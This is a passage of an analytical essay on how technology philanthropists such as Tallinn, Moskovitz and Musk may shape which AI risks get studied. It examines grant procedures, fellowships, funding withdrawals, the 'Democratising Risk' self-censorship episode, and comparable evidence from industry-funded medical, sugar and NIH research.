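Lovely's survey covers executives, who have to reassure customers and regulators and so may be less free to enjoy apocalyptic talk than a donor who has retired from the company he or she founded. The survey is also from 2024, and people at AI companies have since issued starker warnings. But it is still evidence against the idea that owning a technology company is enough to make such talk attractive.

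Critics reply that blaming someone for endangering the world still treats them as important enough to do so. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "critihype" for criticism that accepts a product's most inflated claims and then worries about the consequences. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives the example of an alarming episode with GPT-4. OpenAI's account of it left out the prompts and other help that people had supplied. The article suggests that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can’t buy".

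Labour criticism gives an owner no such publicity. A report on warehouse injuries makes Amazon look like one more demanding employer. In These Times' *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* adds that hype about AI helps employers by "scaring workers into compliance". A warning that AI could overpower humanity may therefore give an owner more power over staff who fear that it will replace them, even when the warning blames him.

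The reply is plausible for companies with something to sell, but less so for donors. OpenAI may win customers if people think GPT-4 is frighteningly capable, but Moskovitz and Tuna don't sell the systems their grantees warn about. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode also criticises executives. He says they want to exaggerate what their software can do and help write the rules for it, while avoiding rules that would limit AI's effects on labour.

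The first premise also risks becoming impossible to refute. If both praise and blame flatter an owner, nothing published about AI could count against it. To be testable, it would have to specify which accusations owners welcome and which they resent. Zuckerberg's efforts to quieten Musk suggest that owners resent at least some accusations of catastrophic danger.

Sam Altman's early warnings about AI may have been sincere or strategic. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would die. Lovely believes that the early fear was sincere and that Altman played it down as OpenAI grew and came under pressure from investors and regulators. A reader replied that Altman could also have used the fear to win support for OpenAI and then dropped it when it became inconvenient.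 Lovely largely accepted that this was possible.

A donor who owns no AI company can be a rescuer without being to blame for the danger. The story therefore flatters Buterin more than Musk, because in Buterin's version other people are building the dangerous machines. But Buterin has no large workforce, so the second premise doesn't apply to him. It applies to Bezos, but he rejects the story in the first premise. Of the five people in the table, only Musk clearly fits both premises.

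### Evidence on self-image and giving

Psychologists have good evidence that self-image affects ordinary giving. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier (2009) asked people to earn money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys. Participants worked harder for a widely admired charity if they had to tell others afterwards how much they had raised. Concern for the charity alone does not explain the extra effort, since the charity needed the money just as much when participants did not have to tell anyone.

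In *Both selfishness and selflessness start with the self* (2017), Ashley Whillans, Eugene Caruso and Elizabeth Dunn randomly showed people one of two charity appeals, stressing either what an individual can achieve or what a community can achieve together. Wealthier people gave more when they saw the individual appeal. A request to help save humanity through an unusually large gift resembles that appeal, while a union campaign depends on many people acting together. This could make extinction research more attractive than union campaigns to rich donors, even if they have no employees.

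But the wealthier people in such experiments are mostly well-paid professionals who give small amounts. There appears to be no comparable study of the donors who fund existential-risk research. Neither experiment tested whether people refuse to fund research that might criticise them, and the contrast with labour depends most on that part of the third premise.

Anonymous gifts are weak evidence of whether flattery motivates donors. The three cryptocurrency donors who gave to MIRI anonymously can't have been seeking public admiration, but they may still have enjoyed thinking of themselves as rescuers.

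Donors might make the same gifts out of fear as out of vanity. Current Affairs cites an estimate by Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have bought some "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker. Torres suggests that rich people may neglect climate change because they expect to escape the worst of it. By the same reasoning, they should worry about an AI that kills everyone, because no bunker would protect them. *The Irreality of Our Tech Industry Titans* links founders' interest in existential risk to middle age and thoughts of their own deaths, and notes that Larry Ellison of Oracle has put $370 million into research on ageing. A donor with these fears would have reason to fund extinction research even if it made him look foolish.

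## How could a donor's money change which risks are studied?

Donors' motives, whether vanity, fear or conviction, affect research only through decisions such as whom to fund, which topics to invite and when to stop funding. Some of these decisions are well documented in public records. In a 2024 grant round, for instance, panels with different members backed very different organisations. The evidence that researchers keep quiet for fear of offending donors is mostly testimony, and the best-known witnesses said they did not know whether that fear was justified.

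### Choosing whom to fund

By 2023 Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants for AI safety. Campos and Schiff write that this money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways, from training young researchers to helping start new organisations. Outsiders can see whom it funded, but not how its staff compared applicants. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is easier to study because it publishes its procedure and a breakdown of its results.

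The procedure is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the early stages in its 2026 rules and the later ones in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

1. An organisation applies. Its application also counts as a request for a "speculation grant", an early payment that guarantees consideration in the main round.
2. People called Speculators decide on these requests. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses them, and they weigh his priorities alongside their own reasoning.
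3. The fund and its donors invite a panel of Recommenders, which changes every round. A Recommender can bring in an applicant whom the Speculators passed over, but this is rare.
4. For each application, a Recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
5. The Recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
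6. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
7. Software allocates the money in small steps, typically $1,000. Each step goes to the Recommender whom Tallinn currently values most, and from there to that Recommender's best remaining option.
8. In the 2024 round, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

The fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure excludes applicants who were never evaluated, so it isn't the share of all applicants who get one.

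Suppose a donor has $600,000 and appoints two Recommenders, Ruth and Sam. Ana applies for her study of runaway AI, Ben for his centre on contract labour, and Mei for a project on pandemics. To keep the arithmetic simple, grants are made in multiples of $100,000. The table shows the value each Recommender places on each successive $100,000.

| Applicant | Ruth's values | Sam's values |
|---|---|---|
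| Ana (runaway AI) | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Mei (pandemics) | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| Ben (contract labour) | 1, 0 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |

If the donor trusts Ruth and Sam equally, they take turns, starting with Ruth. She gives Ana $100,000 and Sam gives Ben $100,000, then both do so again. Ruth now values a first $100,000 for Mei at 7 and a third for Ana at 6, so she gives to Mei. Sam also valued Mei's first $100,000 at 7, but Mei already has that money, and he values her second at 5. He gives Ben a third $100,000, which he values at 6.

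Now suppose the donor trusts Ruth more. He values her first turn at 10, her second at 9 and so on, while Sam's turns start at 6.5. Ruth gets the first four turns, Sam gets the fifth, and Ruth gets the sixth and last.

| What the donor or his appointees decide | Ana | Mei | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Ruth and Sam equally | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Trust Ruth more | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
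| Replace Sam with someone who shares Ruth's values | $400,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Trust both equally, but Speculators turn Ben away and nobody brings him back | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

When the donor trusts Sam less, Ben loses $200,000, even though neither Recommender has changed a number. The donor never has to express an opinion about contract labour. But the procedure also protects Ben somewhat, because he needs only one enthusiastic Recommender and Ruth cannot veto him.

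The 2024 round shows how much the choice of Recommenders can matter. Six people served on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track, and all three panels could consider every eligible application. The Fairness panel recommended $2.26 million. About 93% of this was for nine organisations that neither other panel recommended funding, including an AI governance laboratory at Brown University and a programme on AI at Cambridge. The Main panel's largest recommendation was $1.5 million for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, for which the Fairness panel recommended nothing.

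These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because once one panel has funded an organisation, another has less reason to do so, as with Sam and Mei. Still, a round with only the Main panel would probably have left several of the nine with little or nothing.

The Fairness panel also recommended $5,000 for Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that has supported Kenyan content moderators in their dispute with Facebook's owner. So some of Tallinn's money reached a group that works on labour conditions in the technology industry, though the grant was a tiny part of the $19 million the panels recommended. The published list doesn't show how much Foxglove asked for.

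The fund relies mainly on varied panels to avoid favouring a single point of view. According to a description of the fund on Granted AI, a website that lists grants, donors' priorities play a "guiding role" but assessors may depart from them. Variety is hard to achieve in a small field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a Recommender three times, recalled that in the 2021 round Tallinn looked for varied perspectives and chose panel members partly at random. Most of that round's $9.6 million still went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement.

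Recommenders also have little time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) says he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Recommenders in a hurry will find it easier to trust familiar organisations, which helps applicants who already know people in the field.

### Calls for proposals that name a topic

A donor can also steer existing researchers by announcing what he wants to fund. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records that in 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund held a grant round only for proposals on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". These are mechanisms built into AI chips that could enforce limits on the chips' use or prove that an owner had kept to those limits. A chip engineer who had planned to study energy use would have had a good reason to switch to this topic.

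Such calls can also broaden a field. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* invites Fairness Track applications for work on monopolies in advanced AI, abuses of power that arise from unfair discrimination, and giving the global majority more say over the technology, all common subjects in AI ethics. The fund also announced separate rounds of $2–4 million each on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

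None of the Fairness Track's objectives mentions pay or working conditions. Ben could still apply, perhaps by presenting his centre's work as research on abuses of power. If he then spent less time on wages and more on discrimination, the funding call would have changed what he studied even though he got the money.

Applicants adapt to assessors' tastes even when a call names no topic. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz observed that applicants did better if they fitted an established cause and associated with insiders. An open call also makes assessment harder, because a panel has to compare proposals as different as a chip design and a study of monopoly, and may fall back on familiar names.

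### Fellowships that decide who enters the field

AI safety had no established degree programmes or credentials when donors began to build it up. Campos and Schiff describe how donors had to support people without the usual signs of competence, and paid for online courses and training programmes to help fill this gap. MATS, which grew out of a student project at Stanford, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Newcomers often take up their mentors' research questions as well as their methods.

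Training can change a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a field's researchers work on runaway AI, and each year a fraction r of all researchers leave at random and fellows replace them. If a fraction f of the fellows work on runaway AI, its share of the field after n years is

sₙ = f + (s₀ − f)(1 − r)ⁿ

With s₀ = 0.5, f = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the share rises from 50% to about 70% in five years, even though no researcher has switched topics. If a survey asked researchers whether a donor had ever influenced them, they could all honestly answer no.

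The safeguard is to recruit mentors and selectors from other fields, such as labour economics or public health. But a fellowship can't teach much of a subject in a few months, and fellows with little shared training may be less able to help one another. Several specialised fellowships would avoid that problem, provided different people chose the fellows for each.

A donor can also influence public discussion through fellowships. The 2024 round included a recommendation of $520,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and places them in newsrooms. The newsrooms control what they publish, but the fellowship affects how many reporters have time to cover AI.

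### Placing staff in government

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid AI specialists to work in Washington. Its fellows worked in congressional offices, think tanks and federal departments, including Defense and Homeland Security. Critics told Politico that the fellows might draw lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, or encourage licensing rules that would favour the leading AI companies. Horizon denied promoting any particular policy.

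The reporting established who funded the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow had changed a law. Congressional offices chose to host them, and an office already worried about AI may have been more willing to take one. Still, government staff help to choose the subjects of hearings and the aims of public research programmes, so a donor who pays for such staff may influence research without funding it.

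Donors also fund organisations outside government that advise it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of existential-risk research, Cremer and Kemp point out that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience carries the recommendations of prominent existential-risk scholars to the British government. Tallinn's fund recommended almost $1.1 million for the centre in 2024.

AI companies had a similar arrangement in Washington. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If Horizon had closed, lawmakers would still have had advisers whose salaries came partly from the technology industry.

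Disclosure rules help a little, since a senator can then take a fellow's background into account. A ban on fellows working on matters that affect their funders would be stronger, but it might exclude AI specialists from AI policy altogether. Congress could also pay for its own experts. It did so through the Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year.

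### Withdrawal

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would stop funding some topics, which together made up less than 5% of Open Philanthropy's annual grantmaking. Good Ventures also no longer planned to expand into new causes by default. People in the field soon worked out that the affected topics included the possible consciousness of AI systems, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and some projects connected with the rationalist community.

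Moskovitz said in public comments that he and Tuna were limited by attention and energy as well as money, and that unusual grants used up all three and could damage the reputation of their other work. He didn't publish a full list of the topics they would stop funding, because he thought more details would give critics more to attack.

The effect on some grantees was serious. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, had relied on Open Philanthropy for much of its income. Late in 2024 it asked the public for about $3 million to cover 2025. Tallinn's fund recommended $513,500 for Lightcone in 2024, about a sixth of that sum.

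In this case the donors' concern for their reputation changed what they funded, without anyone having to show that the research was bad. The topics they dropped were odd or controversial, so the episode is not direct evidence about labour research. It does suggest that professional grantmakers have limited power to protect a topic once the donors no longer want to defend it. Other grantees could also infer which subjects might embarrass the donors next.

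Longer notice and a final grant give people time to find other money. A donor can also promise a minimum in advance, as Tallinn did for 2020–2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. He tied the promise to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. For 2021 he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $718.11, which came to $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $22 million.

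The promise protected grantees as a group if Tallinn lost interest, but not if the price of ether fell. A 75% lower price would have reduced the minimum to $3.6 million. It also guaranteed nothing to any particular organisation, since Tallinn remained free to spend the money elsewhere. A firm promise to each grantee would protect grantees better, but it would tie up money that a better project might need.

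### "Democratising Risk" and the fear of offending funders

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) when they released "Democratising Risk" on 28 December 2021. Both institutions had received money from technology donors. The paper criticised some of the field's best-known thinkers. Cremer and Kemp's account of writing it is the most detailed public evidence of self-censorship in the field.

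Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the largest possible sum of wellbeing. They accept that each view has serious defenders, but object that few people hold all three, while the research concerns everybody. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

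Cremer and Kemp trace much of the problem to definitions. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Later definitions refer more vaguely to humanity's "potential", but Cremer and Kemp think this hides the value judgement without removing it. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, and to let a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking.

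The approach may also affect which remedies researchers recommend. Cremer and Kemp note that existential-risk scholars were often willing to halt dangerous biological research, while Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) recommended work on making advanced AI safe instead of stopping or delaying it. They suspect the reason is that advanced AI, unlike risky virus experiments, is central to the techno-utopian future. Their example is now dated, because MIRI and the Future of Life Institute have both since called for a halt or a pause in AI development.

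They say that millionaires and billionaires support the field disproportionately and often hold advisory positions. Elon Musk, for example, sat on CSER's advisory board. They also think the approach appeals to important funders, but they date it to Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s, before most of today's large donors arrived. Their history therefore fits selection better than steering, since donors may have helped an existing view spread but can hardly have created it.

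Cremer and Kemp wrote 28 versions of the paper and had more than 20 people review it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. In a statement released with the paper, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. They said senior scholars had warned them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and that some had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer and Kemp added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

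That admission limits what the case can prove. Cremer and Kemp could report what people had told them, but not how a funder would have acted. They did not name the reviewers, so nobody else could question them. A reviewer who thought the paper was weak might have mentioned funding as a more tactful reason to hold it back. The people who tried to stop publication had also told Cremer and Kemp that the field was already diverse and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or was not dominant, so they disagreed with the paper as well as fearing its effect on funding.

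The warnings are still evidence of self-censorship, because even a mistaken fear can silence people. Other members of the movement privately thanked the authors for saying what they would not dare to write themselves, and some asked the authors not to reveal that they agreed.

A small calculation shows why the fear can be reasonable even when retaliation is unlikely. If a researcher thinks there is a probability p that a paper will cost her centre an amount L, the expected loss is

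p × L

Suppose one donor gives Ana's centre $700,000 a year, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that her labour study would end the gift. The expected loss is $35,000 a year, which may be more than the study is worth to her. If seven donors each gave $100,000 a year and the study carried the same 5% chance of losing only one of them, the expected loss would be $5,000 a year.

Two influential figures tried to ease the authors' worries about funding. William MacAskill replied that he was sorry they had had such worries, and invited anyone seeking money for thorough criticism of effective altruism or longtermism to contact him. Nick Beckstead, who soon afterwards ran the FTX Future Fund, said publicly that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in his funding decisions. In 2022 a contest offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism.

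Such assurances are useful only if researchers believe them, and grantmakers rarely explain a refusal in enough detail for researchers to check whether the assurances were kept. A grantmaker can also reject a critic in good faith because the criticism seems wrong. Prizes help only the critics the judges find persuasive.

Cremer called for larger changes, asking effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers and make funding decisions transparent. These changes would reduce L as well as p, and would help people whose criticism no funder had invited.

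A revised version of the paper, *Democratising Risk*, came out in September 2024 in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which two CSER researchers edited. In it, Cremer and Kemp write that the approach is aligned with the interests of elites who also contribute to existential risk. CSER, which Tallinn co-founded, thus helped to republish a strong attack on the field's dominant ideas. This counts against the claim that donors can suppress such work, but it is weak evidence about papers that authors abandoned earlier.

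### What the safeguards cost

Having several funders would improve Ben's chances if they decided independently. If five independent funders each have a 20% chance of supporting him, his chance of at least one grant is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five follow the same adviser, it is still only 20%. But he would have to write more applications, and Mowshowitz thinks the constant need to justify one's work already distorts research. More funders also give a harmful project a better chance of being funded, because only one of them has to misjudge it.

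Tallinn's fund uses matching pledges to attract other donors. But if it adds two dollars for every outside dollar, a centre that raises $100,000 elsewhere gets $200,000 from Tallinn and still depends on him for two-thirds of the $300,000 total.

An unrestricted endowment protects a centre from a donor withdrawing funding and from the fear of it, but it is expensive. A centre that spends 4% of its endowment a year needs $25 million to support a budget of $1 million. Sustaining Coefficient's 2025 level of AI safety funding this way would take about $8.8 billion, nearly all of Good Ventures' roughly $10 billion. An endowed centre could also continue for decades after its work stopped being useful.

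Unconditional support for a few years is a cheaper compromise. Mowshowitz lives on such support from anonymous benefactors. He says they never try to influence his decisions, though they did choose to fund him.

Publishing the reasons for grants mainly takes staff time. The 2024 comparison between panels was possible only because Tallinn's fund published each panel's recommendations. To show how it chooses among applicants, though, a funder would also need to publish its reasons for refusals, which many applicants would not want made public. If those reasons were published, staff might write bland ones that conceal the real ones. A donor who worries about hostile attention will also want to disclose less, as the Good Ventures withdrawal suggests.

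A rule excluding donors from grant decisions would stop Tallinn from weighting Recommenders or adjusting grants. To work, it would also have to stop him from choosing who decides. Some donors would give less on those terms, or nothing. Those who accepted would hand power to staff or trustees, who have their own favourite topics and, like donors, are hard for outsiders to remove.

A lottery limits everyone's discretion. Assessors first discard unsound applications, then draw the winners at random from the rest. If Ben's proposal is one of 30 sound ones and there is money for ten, he has a one-in-three chance whatever the donor thinks of contract labour. The British Academy has used partial lotteries for small grants, and so has the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. The drawback is that a brilliant proposal can lose to an adequate one. Assessors still decide what counts as sound, and few people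 would allocate a $160 million grant by chance.

Public money would make research less dependent on private fortunes, but it is often slow, and governments have their own preferences. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved a public body away from some present harms without a billionaire's involvement. In the United States, the National Science Foundation cancelled many grants in 2025 because work on diversity or misinformation no longer fitted its priorities.

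Company money can be at least as restrictive. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said she had resigned, while she said it had fired her. The dispute concerned present harms, including bias and energy use, from a technology in which Google had a direct commercial interest.

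A centre could get equal funding from a government, a company and a private donor. If it offended one of them, it would lose a third of its income instead of all of it. But its director might then avoid any topic that troubled even one of the three.

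## What does research on other fields show about funders and research agendas?

In medicine, manufacturer-funded studies reach conclusions that favour the manufacturer more often than other studies do. There is less evidence that money changes which topics researchers choose, and the best of it suggests that getting established scientists to change topics takes a lot of money. There are only a few good studies of philanthropy, but the cases they examine are more like that of an existential-risk centre.

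### Bias in results and bias in topics

Suppose a soft-drink company pays for ten studies of obesity. If one of them wrongly reports that sugar is harmless, that is a bias in results. If all ten are about exercise and correctly report that it helps, there is a bias in topics, because someone who read them all would learn nothing about soft drinks, even though none of them contains an error.

*Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, a Canadian case study, draws the same distinction between a "funding effect" on results and a shift in research agendas. Another team can expose a wrong result by repeating the study, but repeating the ten exercise studies would only confirm them. Researchers can detect a bias in topics only by comparing the funded studies with what other funders would have paid for.

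Critics of technology billionaires' funding mainly object that it influences which risks researchers study. Biased drug trials show that funding can affect a study's results, but they can't show that a researcher would have chosen a different topic with a different funder.

### Sponsored drug trials

The main summary of the medical evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research. It combines 75 papers, each comparing studies sponsored by drug or medical device manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The 2017 review was still the version on Cochrane's site in August 2026.

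| What the reviewers compared | Industry studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | No grade given |

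A ratio of 1.34 means that if 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 industry studies would. The interval for harms extends from well below 1 to well above it, so those four papers are weak evidence either way. The last row shows that some of the bias enters when researchers write up their findings. If 90 out of 100 other studies drew conclusions that matched their results, only about 75 out of 100 industry studies would.

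Poor methods don't explain the difference. Industry studies did about as well as others on random assignment and follow-up, and more often reported satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment).

Some of the bias in drug-trial results may begin with the choice of question, including what the drug is compared with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials tested the sponsor's drug against a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can't show doctors whether a competitor's drug works better. Sponsors can also leave unfavourable studies unpublished.

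*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a more recent study, found a similar pattern in 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both groups had industry money, so this comparison can't show what fully independent trials would have found.

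These findings apply poorly to existential-risk research. A drug company sells the product being tested and can earn a lot from one good result, while Moskovitz and Tuna have no comparable interest in the result of a paper on runaway AI. Many drug trials would also never take place without the manufacturer's money. An AI company that pays outsiders to test its own model is a closer parallel, because it sells the model and may be able to choose the tests.

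### Food, sugar and alcohol

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed studies of how industry affects the choice of research topics. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, cites the review as evidence that companies can move entire fields towards topics that serve commercial interests.

In another study, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. A company that sells processed food would presumably prefer people to blame obesity on too little exercise, so the pattern is suspicious. But the percentages don't show what the same researchers would have studied with public money. If publicly funded projects were divided in the same way, the industry would have changed nothing. The companies may also have selected scientists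 who already studied exercise.

Researchers disagree about how far companies have skewed academic agendas in general. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports findings on both sides and criticises the methods behind all of them. Most of this research relies on case studies or on asking researchers and university managers, who may not notice what influences them. The studies also look only at direct links with companies, so they miss any effect on academics who never took company money but followed colleagues who did. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* collects complaints from alcohol researchers that industry pays only for certain kinds of question, and warns that these are opinions.

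Historians of the sugar industry have better evidence, because they can read its internal documents. *In defense of sugar* describes an industry-commissioned review of research on diet and heart disease, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1967. The review's senior author, Fredrick Stare, chaired Harvard's nutrition department and had advised the industry's research foundation since 1965. The review stressed doubts about the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat. Cristin Kearns and colleagues brought the case to wide attention in 2016.

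The review is an example of biased conclusions, though people often cite the case as an example of a distorted research agenda. It could have affected which topics were studied only indirectly, if later scientists and funders read it and lost interest in sugar. By the 1980s the fat theory had largely displaced the sugar theory, but both had supporters regardless of the review, and nobody knows how much it contributed. *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health* names Stare among the fat theory's main proponents, so he may have believed what he wrote. It also notes that some people contest claims about the industry's influence.

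A federal programme against tooth decay is a clearer example of influence on which topics are studied. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, used internal documents to trace the sugar industry's influence on the programme, which the National Institute of Dental Research launched in 1971. If an industry can influence taxpayer-funded research, a list of who paid for each study will miss part of that industry's effect.

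In all these cases, the company sold a product that the neglected research might have harmed. Some AI donors are in the same position, but most are not, especially those whose wealth lies outside AI.

### Technology companies and AI academics

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. To study academics who work on AI, they searched for the funding sources of computer scientists at four universities. Most of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company at some point.

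The study measures how many academics could be influenced, but it doesn't compare their work with that of colleagues without such funding. The tobacco comparison is relevant because the companies sell AI products. But many recipients would have worked on AI anyway, and the field existed long before these companies did. The study also matters for critics of existential-risk research, because a university department that works on present harms may rely on technology money too.

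### The price of moving a scientist

The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction by studying the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists can propose their own ideas to the NIH, but it also issues calls that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers used data on 453 calls from 2006 to 2009 and on what the applicants had published.

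*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists who submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their publications were closer to the topic of the call. Since the proposals were equally good, the grant itself probably caused the difference, which is good evidence that funders can steer research. The effect faded after four to five years.

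Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money it would take to get them to change subject. If a scientist ignores a generous call slightly outside her subject, the money on offer doesn't make up for the burden of moving. He calculated that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million before taking on a project 30% different from their earlier work.

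Suppose Priya studies brain tumours in adults, and a project on children's tumours would be 30% different from what she has done before. The NIH offers $2.5 million, and she has an even chance of winning all of it. She can therefore expect

0.5 × $2.5 million = $1.25 million

This is less than a third of $4 million, so she will probably not apply. Her colleague Tom does apply, because he already studies children's tumours and would hardly have to change his work. The NIH gets its research on children's tumours without anyone changing subject.

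Tom's case seems typical. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that researchers' decisions to apply depended much less on the size of the award than on how closely the call fitted their past work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. When a funder names a topic, much of what looks like steering may therefore be the selection of researchers who already do similar work.

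The $4 million figure is a rough estimate. Myers's 2018 draft used a different measure and found that even a "qualitatively small" change of direction required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published paper, Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), also concludes that switching is expensive, but adds that the scientists who applied for the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the cost.

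Like a philanthropist and unlike a drug company, the NIH has no product to sell. But its applicants had laboratories and years of specialised training, and could apply for other grants. A philosopher who moves from nuclear war to AI needs no new equipment, and if her centre has only one donor, she may have to choose between changing topic and losing her job. She might therefore switch for far less funding than an NIH applicant would.

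New researchers have no earlier work to abandon. At $4 million each, the $351 million that Coefficient committed in 2025 would shift the research of about 88 established biomedical scientists by 30%, and that is slightly fewer people than MATS trains at a time. Myers's results therefore make it less likely that donors can redirect a mature field, but they provide little evidence about donors who build a young field by choosing who enters it.

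### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation is a well-known example of a philanthropic funder in a young field. Warren Weaver, who ran its natural-science programme from 1932, gave grants to people who applied the methods of physics and chemistry to living things. In 1938 he called this work "molecular biology", which is still its name.

Historians disagree about how much difference Weaver made. Some physicists and chemists were already becoming interested in biology, so he could support them without having to persuade anyone to take it up. The subject would probably have developed without him, though perhaps more slowly and with different priorities.

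The foundation's fortune came from oil, but its biology grants had little to do with selling oil. In this respect, they are a closer parallel to Moskovitz's AI grants than any drug trial is. Bostrom, too, had his ideas before he had large donors.

### Economics lessons for judges

From 1976, a two-week economics course gave its donors a chance to influence American federal judges, who did not depend on them for money. The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the course, and businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of it. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

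Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how judges' decisions changed after the course, using about 200,000 appeal cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. They compared the change in each judge's decisions with changes among judges on the same court who attended in other years. The organisers admitted judges in order of application and often had more applicants than places, so they did not pick judges who already agreed with them.

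After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against labour and environmental agencies 16–17 percentage points more often. Lower-court judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

Ash and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people not already voting a certain way whom the course moved to do so. In cases on labour and regulation, 46% of votes were already conservative before the course, which left 54% that could change. Their most cautious estimate is that conservative votes rose by 5 points:

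0.05 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 9%

They cite a similar figure of 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting.

The findings on votes against agencies are less secure than they appear from those numbers. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes had begun to shift in the three years before they attended, so some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. The effect also disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each case rather than to each judge's year of work.

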